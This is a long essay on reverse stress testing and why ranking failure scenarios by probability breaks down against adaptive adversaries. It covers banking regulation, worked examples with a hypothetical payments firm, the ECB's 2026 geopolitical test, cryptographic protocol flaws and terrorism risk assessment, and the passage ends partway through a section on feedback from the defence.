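# Why ranking failure scenarios by plausibility breaks down when adversaries choose them

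## How reverse stress testing finds the most plausible failure

A reverse stress test starts from a defined failure and searches backward for events that could cause it. Banks and their supervisors adopted the method after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The search usually finds far more candidate events than a firm can prepare for, so analysts must choose among them, and in finance they usually pick the most probable one. This works reasonably well for recessions, currency moves and other shocks that nobody aims at the firm. It is less reliable when someone wants the failure and can choose how to cause it, whether by robbing a payment system or by manipulating an AI model into giving dangerous help.

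A *breaking scenario* is any set of events that produces the failure. The *plausibility* of a scenario is its probability under a reference distribution (a statistical model of the underlying shocks) or in expert judgement, before anyone has modelled an attacker's choice. Understanding the rule in its usual setting, where there is no attacker, makes it easier to see what an attacker disrupts.

### From scenario to loss, and back again

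In an ordinary stress test, the analyst picks a shock, applies it to the bank's books and calculates the loss. Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, mention two standard shocks, a rise of 300 basis points (three percentage points) in interest rates and a 30% fall in equity markets. In a reverse stress test, the analyst starts with a given loss, or some other failure such as insolvency, and looks for the joint movements in rates, prices and defaults that could produce it.

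In a forward stress test, somebody has to think of the scenario and then persuade colleagues to take it seriously. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, criticised how banks had done this before the financial crisis in its *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009). Banks' "severe" scenarios typically produced losses of no more than a quarter's earnings, and boards and senior managers often dismissed more extreme ones as implausible. The Committee therefore asked banks to also start from a known outcome, such as breaching capital ratios or running out of cash, and ask what could cause it. A bank with a large exposure to complex structured credit, for instance, could have asked what would cause losses like those of the crisis, and then checked whether its hedges would still work if nobody was trading. The Committee has since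 replaced the 2009 text, but supervisors still use the technique, most recently in the European Central Bank's 2026 exercise on geopolitical risk.

The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, announced a stricter stress-testing regime on 11 December 2009, according to its own later list of statements. As Hamilton (2010) described the new requirement, firms had to identify and assess the scenarios "most likely" to make their business model unviable. The regulator considered a business model unviable once the market lost confidence in the firm, which could happen well before its regulatory capital ran out. The version of the rule dated 14 December 2010 in the PRA Rulebook requires a firm to test its business plan "to failure" and to assess how likely the circumstances behind that failure are. Britain therefore required firms to consider likelihood from the start, although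 the rule prescribed no formula for it.

### The most probable breaking scenario

Academics supplied the formula. Write x for a list of shocks, L(x) for the loss they cause, ℓ for the loss at which the firm fails, and f(x) for the probability density of x under the reference distribution. The standard reverse stress test then solves:

maximise f(x) over all x with L(x) ≥ ℓ.

When shocks can take any value on a continuous scale, each exact combination has probability zero, so analysts compare scenarios by their probability density, f, instead. If f is ten times as high at one scenario as at another, a small region around the first is about ten times as probable as a region of the same size around the second.

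Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, state the same problem slightly differently. Their stress scenario is the point where the density of the shocks is highest, *given that* the loss has reached the threshold. The two versions agree because conditioning on failure removes every harmless scenario and divides the density of the rest by the same number, the overall probability of failure, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

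Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, call the solution the *design point*, a term from structural reliability, where engineers use it for the most probable point at which a structure fails. They also show why the design point normally lies exactly on the boundary of failure. If a scenario pushes the firm's loss past that boundary, a milder version with all its shocks slightly closer to their ordinary values will still break the firm, provided the loss varies smoothly. Under the usual bell-shaped distributions, the milder scenario is also more probable, so the original cannot have been the most probable failure.

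If the shocks follow a joint normal distribution, maximising density comes down to minimising a distance. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a scenario x from the average scenario μ is the square root of

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each shock varies and how the shocks move together. Traccucci, Dumontier and colleagues (2019), in *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios*, compare it to the familiar z-score, which counts how many standard deviations a single number lies from its mean. The Mahalanobis distance does this for several numbers at once and allows for their habit of moving together. Take two shocks with a correlation of 0.8, each measured in standard deviations. A scenario in which both rise by 2 lies at a distance of about 2.1, because joint rises are what one expects of such a pair. If one rises by 2 and the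 other falls by 2, the distance is about 6.3, although neither shock is any larger than before. Scenarios at the same distance form an ellipse around the average (an ellipsoid, with more shocks), and every point on it has the same density. Finding the design point then amounts to inflating the ellipse until it first touches the failure boundary.

Grundke and Pliszka (2015), in *A macroeconomic reverse stress test*, used US data and a simplified bank that borrows short-term and lends long-term. They reduced the interest-rate curve to a few components to limit the number of shocks, estimated a joint distribution for these and the other risk factors, and searched the possible scenarios for those that would exactly use up the bank's capital buffer. The most probable of these combined an economic downturn with a steeper interest-rate curve, roughly what a banker would have guessed for such a portfolio.

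### A payments firm with two systems

A hypothetical payments firm runs two systems. System 1 can suffer a shock x₁, and system 2 a shock x₂. The shocks are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The firm's loss is 3x₁ + 4x₂, so a shock to system 2 causes a larger loss than an equal shock to system 1. The firm fails when the loss reaches 15.

With independent standard normal shocks, the ellipses are circles and the Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance from the origin. The design point is therefore the point on the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 15 nearest to (0, 0). The shortest path from the origin to the line meets it at a right angle, so the design point lies in the direction (3, 4). Setting x₁ = 3k and x₂ = 4k gives 25k = 15, so k = 0.6 and the design point is (1.8, 2.4), at a distance of 3 from the origin.

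| Scenario (x₁, x₂) | Loss | Distance | Density relative to the design point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.8, 2.4) | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 3.75) | 15 | 3.75 | about 1/13 |
| (5, 0) | 15 | 5 | about 1/3,000 |
| (3, 4) | 25 | 5 | about 1/3,000 |

Relative density is e^(−(d² − 9)/2), where d is the scenario's distance. For (5, 0), it is e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. A firm can fail through system 1 alone, but under this distribution such a shock is thousands of times less plausible than a moderate shock to both systems.

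The probability that the firm fails at all covers every breaking scenario, not only the design point. The total loss is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and the firm fails if the loss is at least three standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 0.135%. But when the loss is a weighted sum and the shocks are normal, the distance of the design point completely determines this probability, which is much of the reason analysts care about that distance.

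The design point also shows that protection helps most in system 2, which has the larger coordinate. If the firm cuts its exposure to system 2 from 4 to 3, the chance of failure drops from 0.135% to about 0.02%. Cutting its exposure to system 1 from 3 to 2 instead lowers the chance only to about 0.04%.

*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) describes a related method, which searches a region of sufficiently plausible scenarios for the worst loss. In the literature that Grundke and Pliszka review, this is the "worst case approach", while fixing the failure and looking for its most plausible cause is the "threshold approach". For the payments firm, both approaches find the same scenario. The worst loss among all scenarios within a distance of 3 is 15, and it occurs at (1.8, 2.4).

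The two methods can give different results in practice, because an analyst using the sister method has to decide how large a region counts as plausible. If the payments firm uses the circle that contains 95% of all joint shocks, the radius is about 2.45 and the worst loss inside it is about 12.2. If the analyst then adds a third, independent shock that has no effect on the firm, the region that holds 95% of joint shocks becomes a sphere of radius 2.8, and the worst loss rises to 14. Traccucci and colleagues discuss this dependence on the number of risk factors but are not very concerned about it, since an extra factor may matter indirectly through its correlation with the others. Breuer and colleagues treat it as a defect and propose a measure of plausibility that avoids it. In the threshold approach, the irrelevant shock stays at zero and the design point doesn't move.

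### Why the rule suits shocks that nobody aims

For a broad class of models, most failures occur near the most probable failure scenarios, at least when failure is rare enough. This needs proof because a scenario can have the highest density even if most failures happen elsewhere. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) proves a version of it. A recurring result in large-deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies how rare events come about, is that an unlikely event tends to happen in the least unlikely way. Deo shows that, given a loss above a high threshold, the shocks concentrate near the most likely configurations that produce such a loss. The chance of finding them more than any fixed distance away shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises.

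Deo measures that distance on a rescaled axis, which changes what "near" means. The payments firm illustrates why, although it isn't strictly an instance of Deo's theorem, which covers shocks that cannot be negative. If we rotate the axes so that one points from the origin to the design point and the other runs along the failure boundary, the shocks are again two independent standard normals. Failure then depends only on the first shock, which has to reach 3. Given failure, the first shock averages about 3.28, so the firm usually fails by a small margin, as expected from the argument about the boundary.

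Conditioning on failure doesn't change the distribution of the position along the boundary, so its standard deviation is still 1. About 95% of failures lie within two units on either side of the line from the origin through the design point. The scenario (5, 0) is four units along the boundary from the design point, and only about one failure in 32,000 lies that far out in that direction. So the design point is a good guide to where failures fall, though they scatter around it a fair amount. If the firm could absorb a loss of 30 instead of 15, the design point would move out to (3.6, 4.8), at distance 6. The standard deviation along the boundary would still be 1, so the scatter would be half as large relative to the distance. Failures concentrate in the sense that the *proportions* of the shocks become predictable, even though their exact sizes do not.

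This result justifies ranking by plausibility, but only under certain conditions. It is asymptotic, so it describes ever rarer failures and gives no guarantee at any particular threshold. Each shock must have fairly light tails, meaning that extreme values become rare quickly, so the result doesn't cover shocks with power-law tails. The loss must also grow roughly in proportion when all the shocks grow together. Finally, the shocks must be drawn from the reference distribution, and an attacker who chooses them breaks this condition.

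### Where the rule strains within finance

Some portfolios can fail in several different ways. Zhou and Nolde found one such portfolio, made up of five currencies, among a bank's real currency portfolios. Its large losses sometimes came with big upward moves in the Canadian and Australian dollar series and sometimes with big downward ones. When they split the data into two regimes, the days in the smaller group fell mostly between December 2015 and February 2016 and between March and June 2020, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In one regime the portfolio's losses rose strongly with the Canadian dollar factor, and in the other they rose as it fell. A density like this can have two peaks, and the standard rule picks only the higher one, even if the other is nearly as high. Zhou and Nolde's practical remedy is to sort the data into regimes and find a stress scenario for each.

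A more basic worry is that everything above takes the reference distribution f as known. If the payments firm's two shocks have a correlation of 0.5, the design point moves only a little, to about (2.03, 2.23), but its distance falls to 2.47 and the chance of failure rises to about 0.68%, five times the figure under independence. The shape of the tails matters too. Traccucci and colleagues took two investment spreads, each with an annual volatility of 10% and with a correlation of 0.25, and asked how extreme it would be for them to lose 10% and 20% in a year. Under a normal distribution, 88.2% of outcomes are less extreme than that. Under a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, only 68% are. With the same scenario and correlation, a fairly unusual outcome becomes one that would be expected to be matched or exceeded about one year in three.

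A model that fits ordinary days well can still get the failures wrong. Deo simulated a reinsurance network and compared the true pattern of extreme losses with the output of a Gaussian copula, a common way of joining individual risks into a joint distribution. In 100,000 draws, the copula produced no loss above the true 99.9th percentile, where the true model would produce about a hundred. The copula had the correct distribution for each risk taken separately, so the error came from how it modelled their joint behaviour in the tail.

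Grundke and Pliszka concluded that limited data leaves reverse stress tests with considerable model and estimation risk, and that the tests need numerous robustness checks. After the crisis, the Basel Committee had called it "problematic" to estimate the probability of stress events in advance, because the statistical relationships behind the estimate tend to break down under stress. It wanted expert judgement to carry more weight. That may help, but the banks' own senior managers had judged the extreme scenarios implausible, so judgement cannot be relied on to correct a bad model.

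For these reasons, practitioners seldom need to rely on a single point. Hurlin and colleagues supplement the design point with two kinds of set. The first is a neighbourhood of breaking scenarios close to the design point, which shows how the scenario changes if the shocks differ slightly. The second contains every breaking scenario whose density is at least a chosen fraction of the design point's, however different the scenario looks, so this is the set that can reveal a second peak. The fraction is e^(−ε/2), where ε is their tolerance parameter.

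For the payments firm, a tolerance of 1 admits scenarios with at least 61% of the design point's density. Along the failure boundary, these lie between (1.0, 3.0) and (2.6, 1.8), so they all involve both systems. Failure through system 2 alone, at (0, 3.75), is included only when the tolerance exceeds 5. To include failure through system 1 alone, at (5, 0), the firm would have to raise the tolerance to 16 and accept scenarios 3,000 times less plausible than the design point. The firm would have little reason to do this for undirected shocks, but an attacker with access only to system 1 could reach the failure boundary only at (5, 0).

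## Scenarios that are drawn and scenarios that are chosen

The payments firm cut its exposure to system 2 from 4 to 3, but this lowered its chance of failure to about 0.02% only if the shocks kept arriving as before, whatever the firm did to protect itself. On the same assumption, a further cut to 2 would lower that chance to about 0.0016%.

Suppose the shocks come from a saboteur rather than from chance, and the saboteur can tamper with either system equally easily, but only one at a time. At the original exposures, breaking the firm takes a shock of 3.75 through system 2 or 5 through system 1, so the saboteur picks system 2. After the first cut, both routes take a shock of 5. The second cut raises the shock needed through system 2 to 7.5, but the firm is no safer from the saboteur, who can still break it with a shock of 5 through system 1.

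The random shocks are *drawn* scenarios, and the saboteur's are *chosen*. A scenario is drawn if nobody adjusts how often it occurs in order to defeat the defence. It is chosen if an actor with aims, information and alternatives selects it. If that actor wants the failure, or something that entails it, they are an *adversary*.

The definition needs the words "for the purpose of defeating it" because the frequency of a drawn scenario can also depend on the defence. If foresters put out every small fire, dead wood builds up and large fires become more likely. An analyst has to estimate the frequency of large fires under that policy, which may be hard, but these fires are still drawn scenarios because no one is choosing them to defeat the policy.

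### Intent, observation and adaptation

People who call a threat "intelligent" usually mean that it intends harm, can observe the defence and can adapt to it. A threat can have one of these properties without the others.

Between November 1944 and April 1945, Japan released roughly 9,000 bomb-carrying balloons into the high-altitude winds that blow towards North America. The attack was deliberate, but the winds determined where the balloons landed, and American censors kept the landings out of the newspapers, so the Japanese military learned very little about the results. For a forester in Oregon, the balloons were therefore a hazard much like lightning, and a map of past landings would have been a reasonable guide to future ones.

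Bacteria adapt without intending or observing anything. When doctors use an antibiotic widely, resistant strains survive and spread, and the drug stops working. Resistant infections count as drawn under the definition, which is a little awkward because the bacteria's response does defeat the defence. Old infection rates mislead a hospital for much the same reason that old crime figures can mislead the police. However, selection can only work on existing variants and cannot plan an approach.

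So intent alone does little to make a ranking by plausibility less reliable, because an analyst can add a steady rate of aimless malice to the reference distribution as one more source of shocks. Observation does more, since it lets the adversary find the weak point before striking, and adaptation lets the adversary abandon a route once the defender has strengthened it. An *adaptive attacker* both observes and adapts. The saboteur at the payments firm is one, which is why the second cut was wasted.

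### Satan's computer

The best-known version of this distinction in computer security comes from *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), by the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham. Engineers usually worry about Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong by accident. People who design cryptographic protocols (short exchanges of messages that let computers identify each other and agree on keys) have to assume an opponent who can alter messages at will. Their task is like programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

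One of their examples is a protocol that Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco published in 1981. Alice wants to share a secret key with Bob. She signs a message containing the key and the time, encrypts the signed message so that only Bob can read it, and sends it to him. Bob decrypts it, checks the signature and knows that the key came from Alice.

However, the part that Alice signed doesn't mention Bob. Bob can remove the outer layer of encryption, encrypt the signed message again for a third person, Charlie, and send it on. Charlie sees Alice's genuine signature on a recent message and concludes that he is talking to Alice. The protocol is only a few lines long, but this flaw went unnoticed until Martín Abadi found it in 1994.

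Random errors on the line would practically never turn a message encrypted for Bob into a valid one for Charlie, so a ranking based on a reference distribution of transmission errors would put this scenario at the bottom. But a dishonest Bob can cause it with two routine operations. Its probability under random errors is not a measure of how hard it is to cause on purpose.

*Nature plays with dice – terrorists do not* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) made the same distinction in operations research. It compared how a defender should divide a budget among several sites when the risk is "probabilistic", like a natural disaster, and when it is "strategic", like terrorism. With a probabilistic risk, the defender minimises expected damage, so each site's damage is weighted by the chance that disaster strikes there. With a strategic risk, the defender minimises the damage at the site the attacker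 would most want to hit, and doesn't use the probabilities. The defender then spends on the worst site until it is no worse than the next one. The payments firm's first cut did this by bringing system 2 level with system 1.

The title slightly overstates the contrast, because attackers sometimes do choose at random. A smuggler who always used the best road would soon meet a customs post on it, so a sensible smuggler varies the route, perhaps randomly. The scenario then looks drawn, and a customs officer could record how often each road is used. But the smuggler chose those frequencies in response to the customs posts, and will change them when the posts move. Real attackers are also less informed and more habitual than the attackers in such models, so past frequencies are still somewhat useful.

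### The unfamiliar and the improbable

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of why the United States failed to foresee the Japanese attack of December 1941. He wrote that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A contingency that nobody has thought about seriously looks strange, so people assume it is unlikely, and it then seems to need no serious thought.

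His remark is about planners and would hold even without an enemy. The bank managers who dismissed severe scenarios before 2007 made the same mistake about drawn shocks. Dismissing a hurricane doesn't make it more likely, but dismissing a method of attack can, because planners leave it unguarded and an adversary who notices has a new reason to use it.

The attack on Pearl Harbor shows how far an adversary may go to make an unlikely method work. In February 1941 the US Navy advised its Pacific commander that aircraft needed about 75 feet of water to drop torpedoes successfully. The harbour was only about 40 feet deep. The navy qualified this advice in June, but the battleships still had no torpedo nets in December. Japanese officers also knew that the harbour was shallow, so they fitted their torpedoes with wooden fins to keep them from diving into the mud and trained their pilots to drop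 them from very low altitude. The American figure had been a fair summary of what torpedoes could do before the Japanese adapted theirs for this attack.

### Five hard cases

The distinction is easy to apply to earthquakes and saboteurs. Other cases depend on whose failure is under analysis.

| Event | Intends the failure? | Observes the defence? | Adapts to defeat it? | Drawn or chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
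| Earthquake | No | No | No | Drawn |
| Bank run | No | Yes | No | Drawn, at a rate the defence affects |
| Speculators attack a currency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chosen |
| Burglar tries door handles | Yes | By trying the handle | Moves to the next door | Drawn for the house, chosen for the street |
| Government closes a trade route | Not the bank's | Not the bank's | Not to the bank's | Drawn for the bank |

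In a bank run, depositors watch the bank and one another closely and act on what they see, but they want their money, and most would much prefer the bank to survive. If the government insures their deposits, they have less reason to run, and they don't look for another way to bring the bank down. The analyst can still rank scenarios by plausibility, provided the reference distribution accounts for the insurance.

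Speculators who bet against a fixed exchange rate make money when the rate breaks, so their goal requires the failure even if they have nothing against the country. In September 1992, speculators sold the pound because they believed Britain couldn't hold it within the European Exchange Rate Mechanism. On 16 September the authorities raised interest rates from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%. The selling continued, and Britain left the mechanism that evening. The speculators had watched the defence and correctly judged that a country in recession couldn't keep rates so high for long. Ordinary economic data would have helped to identify the pound as a likely target. An adversary's choice often depends on weaknesses that have ordinary causes, so such data can help even when the scenario is chosen.

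A burglar who walks down a street trying door handles knows nothing about a house until he reaches it. To one household, his visit is close to a random event, and a lock stops him. But if every house except one locks its door, he gets into that one, so the street may have as many burglaries as before. This is *displacement*, an adversary's move to another target or method when the first is better guarded. The burglar is therefore a drawn risk for a householder but a chosen one for the police, who protect the whole street.

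A government that closes a trade route to hurt an opponent may time the closure to do the most damage. A bank in another country may also lose heavily because its borrowers depended on the route. The government didn't consider the bank, and would have acted the same way if the bank had held twice as much capital.

### The ECB's test of 2026

In 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) had 110 of the banks it supervises work through cases of this kind. Insurance Journal's *ECB Stress Test to Ask Banks Which Geopolitical Risks Would Hurt* (2025) reports that Claudia Buch, who leads the ECB's Supervisory Board, told European lawmakers in July 2025 that the next stress test would look for "firm-specific" geopolitical scenarios that could severely hurt a bank's solvency. The ECB (2025) announced the details on 12 December. Each bank had to identify the most relevant geopolitical events that could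 lower its Common Equity Tier 1 ratio (core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) by at least 300 basis points. The banks were to do this as part of their annual internal assessment of how much capital they need.

The final report, the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), explains the choice of 300 basis points. In EU banking sectors that had lost capital in some year of the past 15 to 20, the median loss was around 225–250 basis points. The "failure" was therefore a bad crisis year, not insolvency, though about a fifth of the banks chose a harsher target. Banks could name up to five trigger events. They could assume changes in interest rates, but no government support beyond what was already approved.

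Most banks built their scenarios from military conflicts, disrupted supplies of energy and other goods, sanctions, loss of economic confidence, political instability and cyberattacks. About a quarter named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil and gas. Escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disputes between China and the United States, and tensions in the Taiwan Strait were also among the conflicts banks mentioned most often. In most scenarios the damage reached the bank through the real economy, and much of it came from loans that borrowers could no longer repay.

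In its press release of 31 July, the ECB (2026) described the task as finding "plausible" scenarios severe enough to do material harm. According to the final report, banks were to design the scenario most relevant and material to them rather than the most likely one. Plausibility was therefore a minimum requirement, whereas the British rule and the standard formula are both used to find the most probable scenario that causes failure.

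The supervisor also used plausibility to check the banks' models, comparing the size of each bank's shocks with the historical record. The ECB reasoned that if a bank needed shocks too large to be statistically plausible to lose 300 basis points, either the bank was unusually safe or its model was not sensitive enough to stress. A low-probability design point therefore does not by itself show that a bank is safe.

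The supervisor concluded that banks could generally turn a geopolitical story into a sensible estimate of losses, but it found plenty to criticise:

- Some banks took a "rather rudimentary approach" to setting the size of their shocks, and some simulations had no clear connection to the bank's most exposed portfolios. In a few, losses on loans moved in an unexpected direction and fell.
- Several banks lost a great deal of capital on paper with hardly any strain on their liquidity, although the two tend to deteriorate together in a crisis. The median liquidity coverage ratio, which has a regulatory minimum of 100%, fell only from 186% to 163%.
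- Some banks expected to keep expanding their balance sheets through the crisis, or to raise capital and sell loans at ambitious prices.

The supervisor was also concerned about how similar the banks' emergency plans were. Some 59% would suspend or cut dividends, 50% would reduce or stop new business, and 40% would sell portfolios or other assets. A sale that works for one bank may fail if dozens of others are selling at the same time. As in a bank run, other people's reactions weaken the defence even though nobody is trying to defeat it. An analyst who models each bank separately will therefore overestimate what these measures can achieve.

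### What the banks could have foreseen

*Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026), an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported on 3 June that some banks had "focused mainly on tariffs". By then there had been a war in the Gulf, and the article's headline was that the test had failed "to see Strait". This could be read as evidence that people who rank scenarios by plausibility prepare for the last shock. Tariffs were certainly familiar, since American tariffs had already been upending world trade when Buch spoke in July 2025.

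The dates make the lesson less clear. The ECB announced the task on 12 December 2025. According to KPMG (2026), a consultancy that advises banks on such exercises, most banks had settled on their scenarios "well before" hostilities broke out in the Gulf in late February. But FIS's *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks*, a software vendor's white paper that apparently dates from mid-March, describes banks as still preparing submissions due by mid-year. The ECB announcement that FIS cites contains no such deadline. Both accounts could be right if banks picked their scenarios in the winter and submitted the finished work months later, in which case they had time to revise.

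A quarter of the banks named the Strait of Hormuz, but the published results do not show whether any of them added it after the fighting began, so we cannot assume that all of them foresaw the risk. KPMG thought that the banks' attention to energy prices "looked prescient", and many of them had modelled how a sharp rise would push companies into insolvency. A bank could therefore have prepared for much of the damage without guessing its cause. The banks that focused on tariffs had to find the scenario most relevant to them, which for a lender to exporters may well have been a trade war. Even if they had been ranking scenarios by probability, a single war would not have proved them wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

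The case only partly supports the argument against ranking by plausibility. States watch their opponents, exploit weaknesses and change their plans, so past frequencies are a poor guide to when a strait will close. But states seldom target a particular bank. If a bank lends less to companies that depend on Gulf energy, no government will look for another way to make it lose 300 basis points. The bank therefore faces a drawn risk whose probability is very hard to estimate. Better intelligence, expert judgement and a wider range of scenarios can all help with that, and the bank does not have to anticipate an opponent's response to them.

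Cyberattacks are different, because the attacker may be aiming at the bank itself. When the ECB asked the 110 banks which non-financial risks could materialise in their scenarios, 86 named cyberattacks and 57 ranked them first. The ECB did not count non-financial risks towards the 300 basis points. Some banks assumed attacks on outside infrastructure, whose effects entered the calculation mainly as bad loans, but an attack on a bank's own systems belonged to a separate list of operational disruptions. The banks worked backward from a capital loss to wars, sanctions and tariffs, but the exercise didn't require them to work backward to an attack by an intruder who had studied their defences.

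## The argument against plausibility ranking, premise by premise

An intruder who has studied a bank's defences is the sort of adversary for whom a plausibility ranking is least reliable. The argument against relying on one has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A plausibility ranking orders breaking scenarios by a probability that the analyst fixed before any attacker chose among them.
2. An attacker orders the same scenarios by what they cost, how likely they are to succeed and what success is worth.
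3. The attacker may find out how the defender has ranked or protected the scenarios, and may change plans in response.
4. The attacker may know things about the scenarios that the defender does not.
5. Therefore, a defender who protects against the most plausible scenarios may leave open the one that the attacker will use.

The conclusion is only that this *may* happen, and premises 1 and 2 are enough to support it, because two people who sort a list by different criteria need not agree on the top item. The obvious repair is to replace the original probability, which is the wrong quantity, with an estimate of what the attacker will do. Premises 3 and 4 matter because the repaired ranking can also fail if the attacker reacts to the defence or knows more than the defender.

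### The wrong quantity

The payments firm fails when 3x₁ + 4x₂ reaches 15, and its design point is (1.8, 2.4). Suppose a saboteur can now tamper with both systems at once, but system 2 is harder to get into, so a unit of shock costs 1 in system 1 and 2 in system 2. The saboteur then solves:

minimise x₁ + 2x₂ over all x with 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 15, where neither shock is negative.

The firm's analyst searched the same failure scenarios for the highest density, not the lowest cost. On the failure boundary, x₂ equals (15 − 3x₁)/4, so the saboteur's cost is 7.5 − 0.5x₁. Each extra unit of shock to system 1 lowers the cost by half a unit, so the lowest-cost plan is to shock only system 1.

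| Scenario (x₁, x₂) | Density relative to the design point | Cost to the saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| (1.8, 2.4) | 1 | 6.6 |
| (0, 3.75) | about 1/13 | 7.5 |
| (5, 0) | about 1/3,000 | 5 |

The saboteur therefore picks (5, 0), although its density is 3,000 times lower than that of the design point. The *cost to break* is the least money, time, skill or exposure an adversary needs to cause the failure. For this firm, it is 5.

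Against this saboteur, the firm should protect system 1 rather than system 2. Cutting the exposure to system 1 from 3 to 2 raises the cost to break to 7.5. Cutting the exposure to system 2 from 4 to 3 helped more against random shocks, but it doesn't help here because (5, 0) still breaks the firm at a cost of 5.

The result depends on what each shock costs the saboteur. If a unit of shock costs 1 in either system, the saboteur attacks only system 2, at a total cost of 3.75, and a firm that followed the design point and protected system 2 would have been right. The saboteur's choice changes when a unit of shock to system 2 costs 4/3 as much as a unit to system 1. The firm cannot learn from the reference distribution whether the actual cost ratio is above or below 4/3.

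Cost is only part of premise 2. Suppose success is worth 20 to the saboteur, and the firm installs an alarm that stops four out of five attempts involving system 1. Attacking system 1 alone, (5, 0), was the saboteur's best option. It still costs 5, but its expected profit falls from 15 to −1 (a one-in-five chance of 20, less the cost of 5). An attack through system 2 alone still yields 12.5, so a saboteur who knows about the alarm switches to system 2.

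### Asking experts how likely an attack is

A defender of plausibility ranking can reply that nobody has to rank attacks by the probability of random shocks. Security analysts often ask experts how likely each attack is, and then calculate:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

Threat is the probability that someone attempts the attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, consider the product of the three, the expected loss, a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argue that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorists and natural or engineered systems. Experts also don't need to give absolute numbers, since they can often judge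 which of two attacks is more likely by comparing how hard they are to carry out.

Ezell and colleagues add that governments already act on intelligence estimates, and that vague words make these estimates worse. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but State Department staff had assumed something much lower. When Kent asked his colleagues on the estimate what they had meant, their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. This is a good reason to write probabilities as numbers, but a weaker reason to trust those numbers, because people who had all agreed to the same sentence gave such different ones.

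The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had already used expert probabilities on a large scale. Its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths, using a method from studies of nuclear reactor accidents. Analysts divided an attack into 17 stages, including the choice of target, the choice of agent and the chance of interception. Experts gave a probability for each possible outcome at each stage, and the analysts treated even the terrorists' decisions as random events.

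The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed this work in 2008. Its *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* argues that, for a problem this complex, the probabilities of an adversary's decisions should be "outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". An expert who supplied such a probability directly would have to mentally work through the terrorists' whole decision, and the reviewers saw no evidence that anyone had done so. They also pointed out that if a discovery completely changed the estimated effects of an agent, the assessment's probability that terrorists would choose it would stay the same. The assessment thus treated terrorists as indifferent to how many people an attack would kill, which conflicts with premise 2.

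The reviewers recommended that DHS model terrorists as people who observe American defences and try to achieve their own aims. They proposed evaluating hypothetical attacks designed to defeat those defences, and did not expect anyone to predict what terrorists would actually do. They acknowledged that this approach would produce a conservative estimate of risk.

The review's later chapter, the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, concludes that the 2006 rankings were probably biased by an unknown amount, and that nobody should base decisions on them until DHS had corrected the deficiencies. This verdict rests partly on premise 2 and partly on plain mistakes the reviewers had found. For example, DHS had to calculate how many attacks a group would carry out before the authorities stopped it, if each further attack had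 a 90% chance of getting through. The correct answer is 10, but the department's first formula gave 1.25 and its replacement gave 91.

The response in DHS (2008) included a letter from Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who had helped poll seven experts on risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that probabilistic risk analysis and event trees (diagrams that follow an attack through its possible outcomes) are useful for terrorism. Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes had reservations about using these methods alone and wanted to supplement them with others. The experts may not have been familiar with the 2006 assessment, and they were asked about the methods in general, so the poll did not settle whether an expert's guess about a terrorist's decision is a sound input. The two sides also disagreed less than it seemed, since the Council's published recommendation was to model intelligent adversaries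 "in addition to" using event trees.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticized the formula itself, arguing that priorities based on it can fail to direct resources to where they would reduce risk most. One problem is that the formula leaves out correlations among its terms. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, illustrate how such dependence can arise with the example of an attacker who waits for a day when the chance of success is at least p.

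Suppose an attack's chance of success at one site varies evenly between 0 and 100% from day to day, while at a second site it is always 60%. An analyst who averages over days will rate the first site at 50% and conclude that the second is more vulnerable. But an attacker who insists on a chance of at least 90% waits about ten days on average, then strikes the first site with an average success rate of 95%. A less patient attacker would succeed less often, so the first site's vulnerability depends on how long the attacker will wait.

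The multiplication is still correct if each term is conditional on the attacker's decision to strike, but the analyst can't fill in the terms without knowing how the attacker makes that decision.

### Feedback from the defence

Even an accurate estimate of an attacker's plans can become false once the attacker learns of it. In an example from Brown and Cox, experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to work. The attacker therefore chooses the third. The ranking is *self-defeating* because the two attacks it rated most likely now have no chance of happening.

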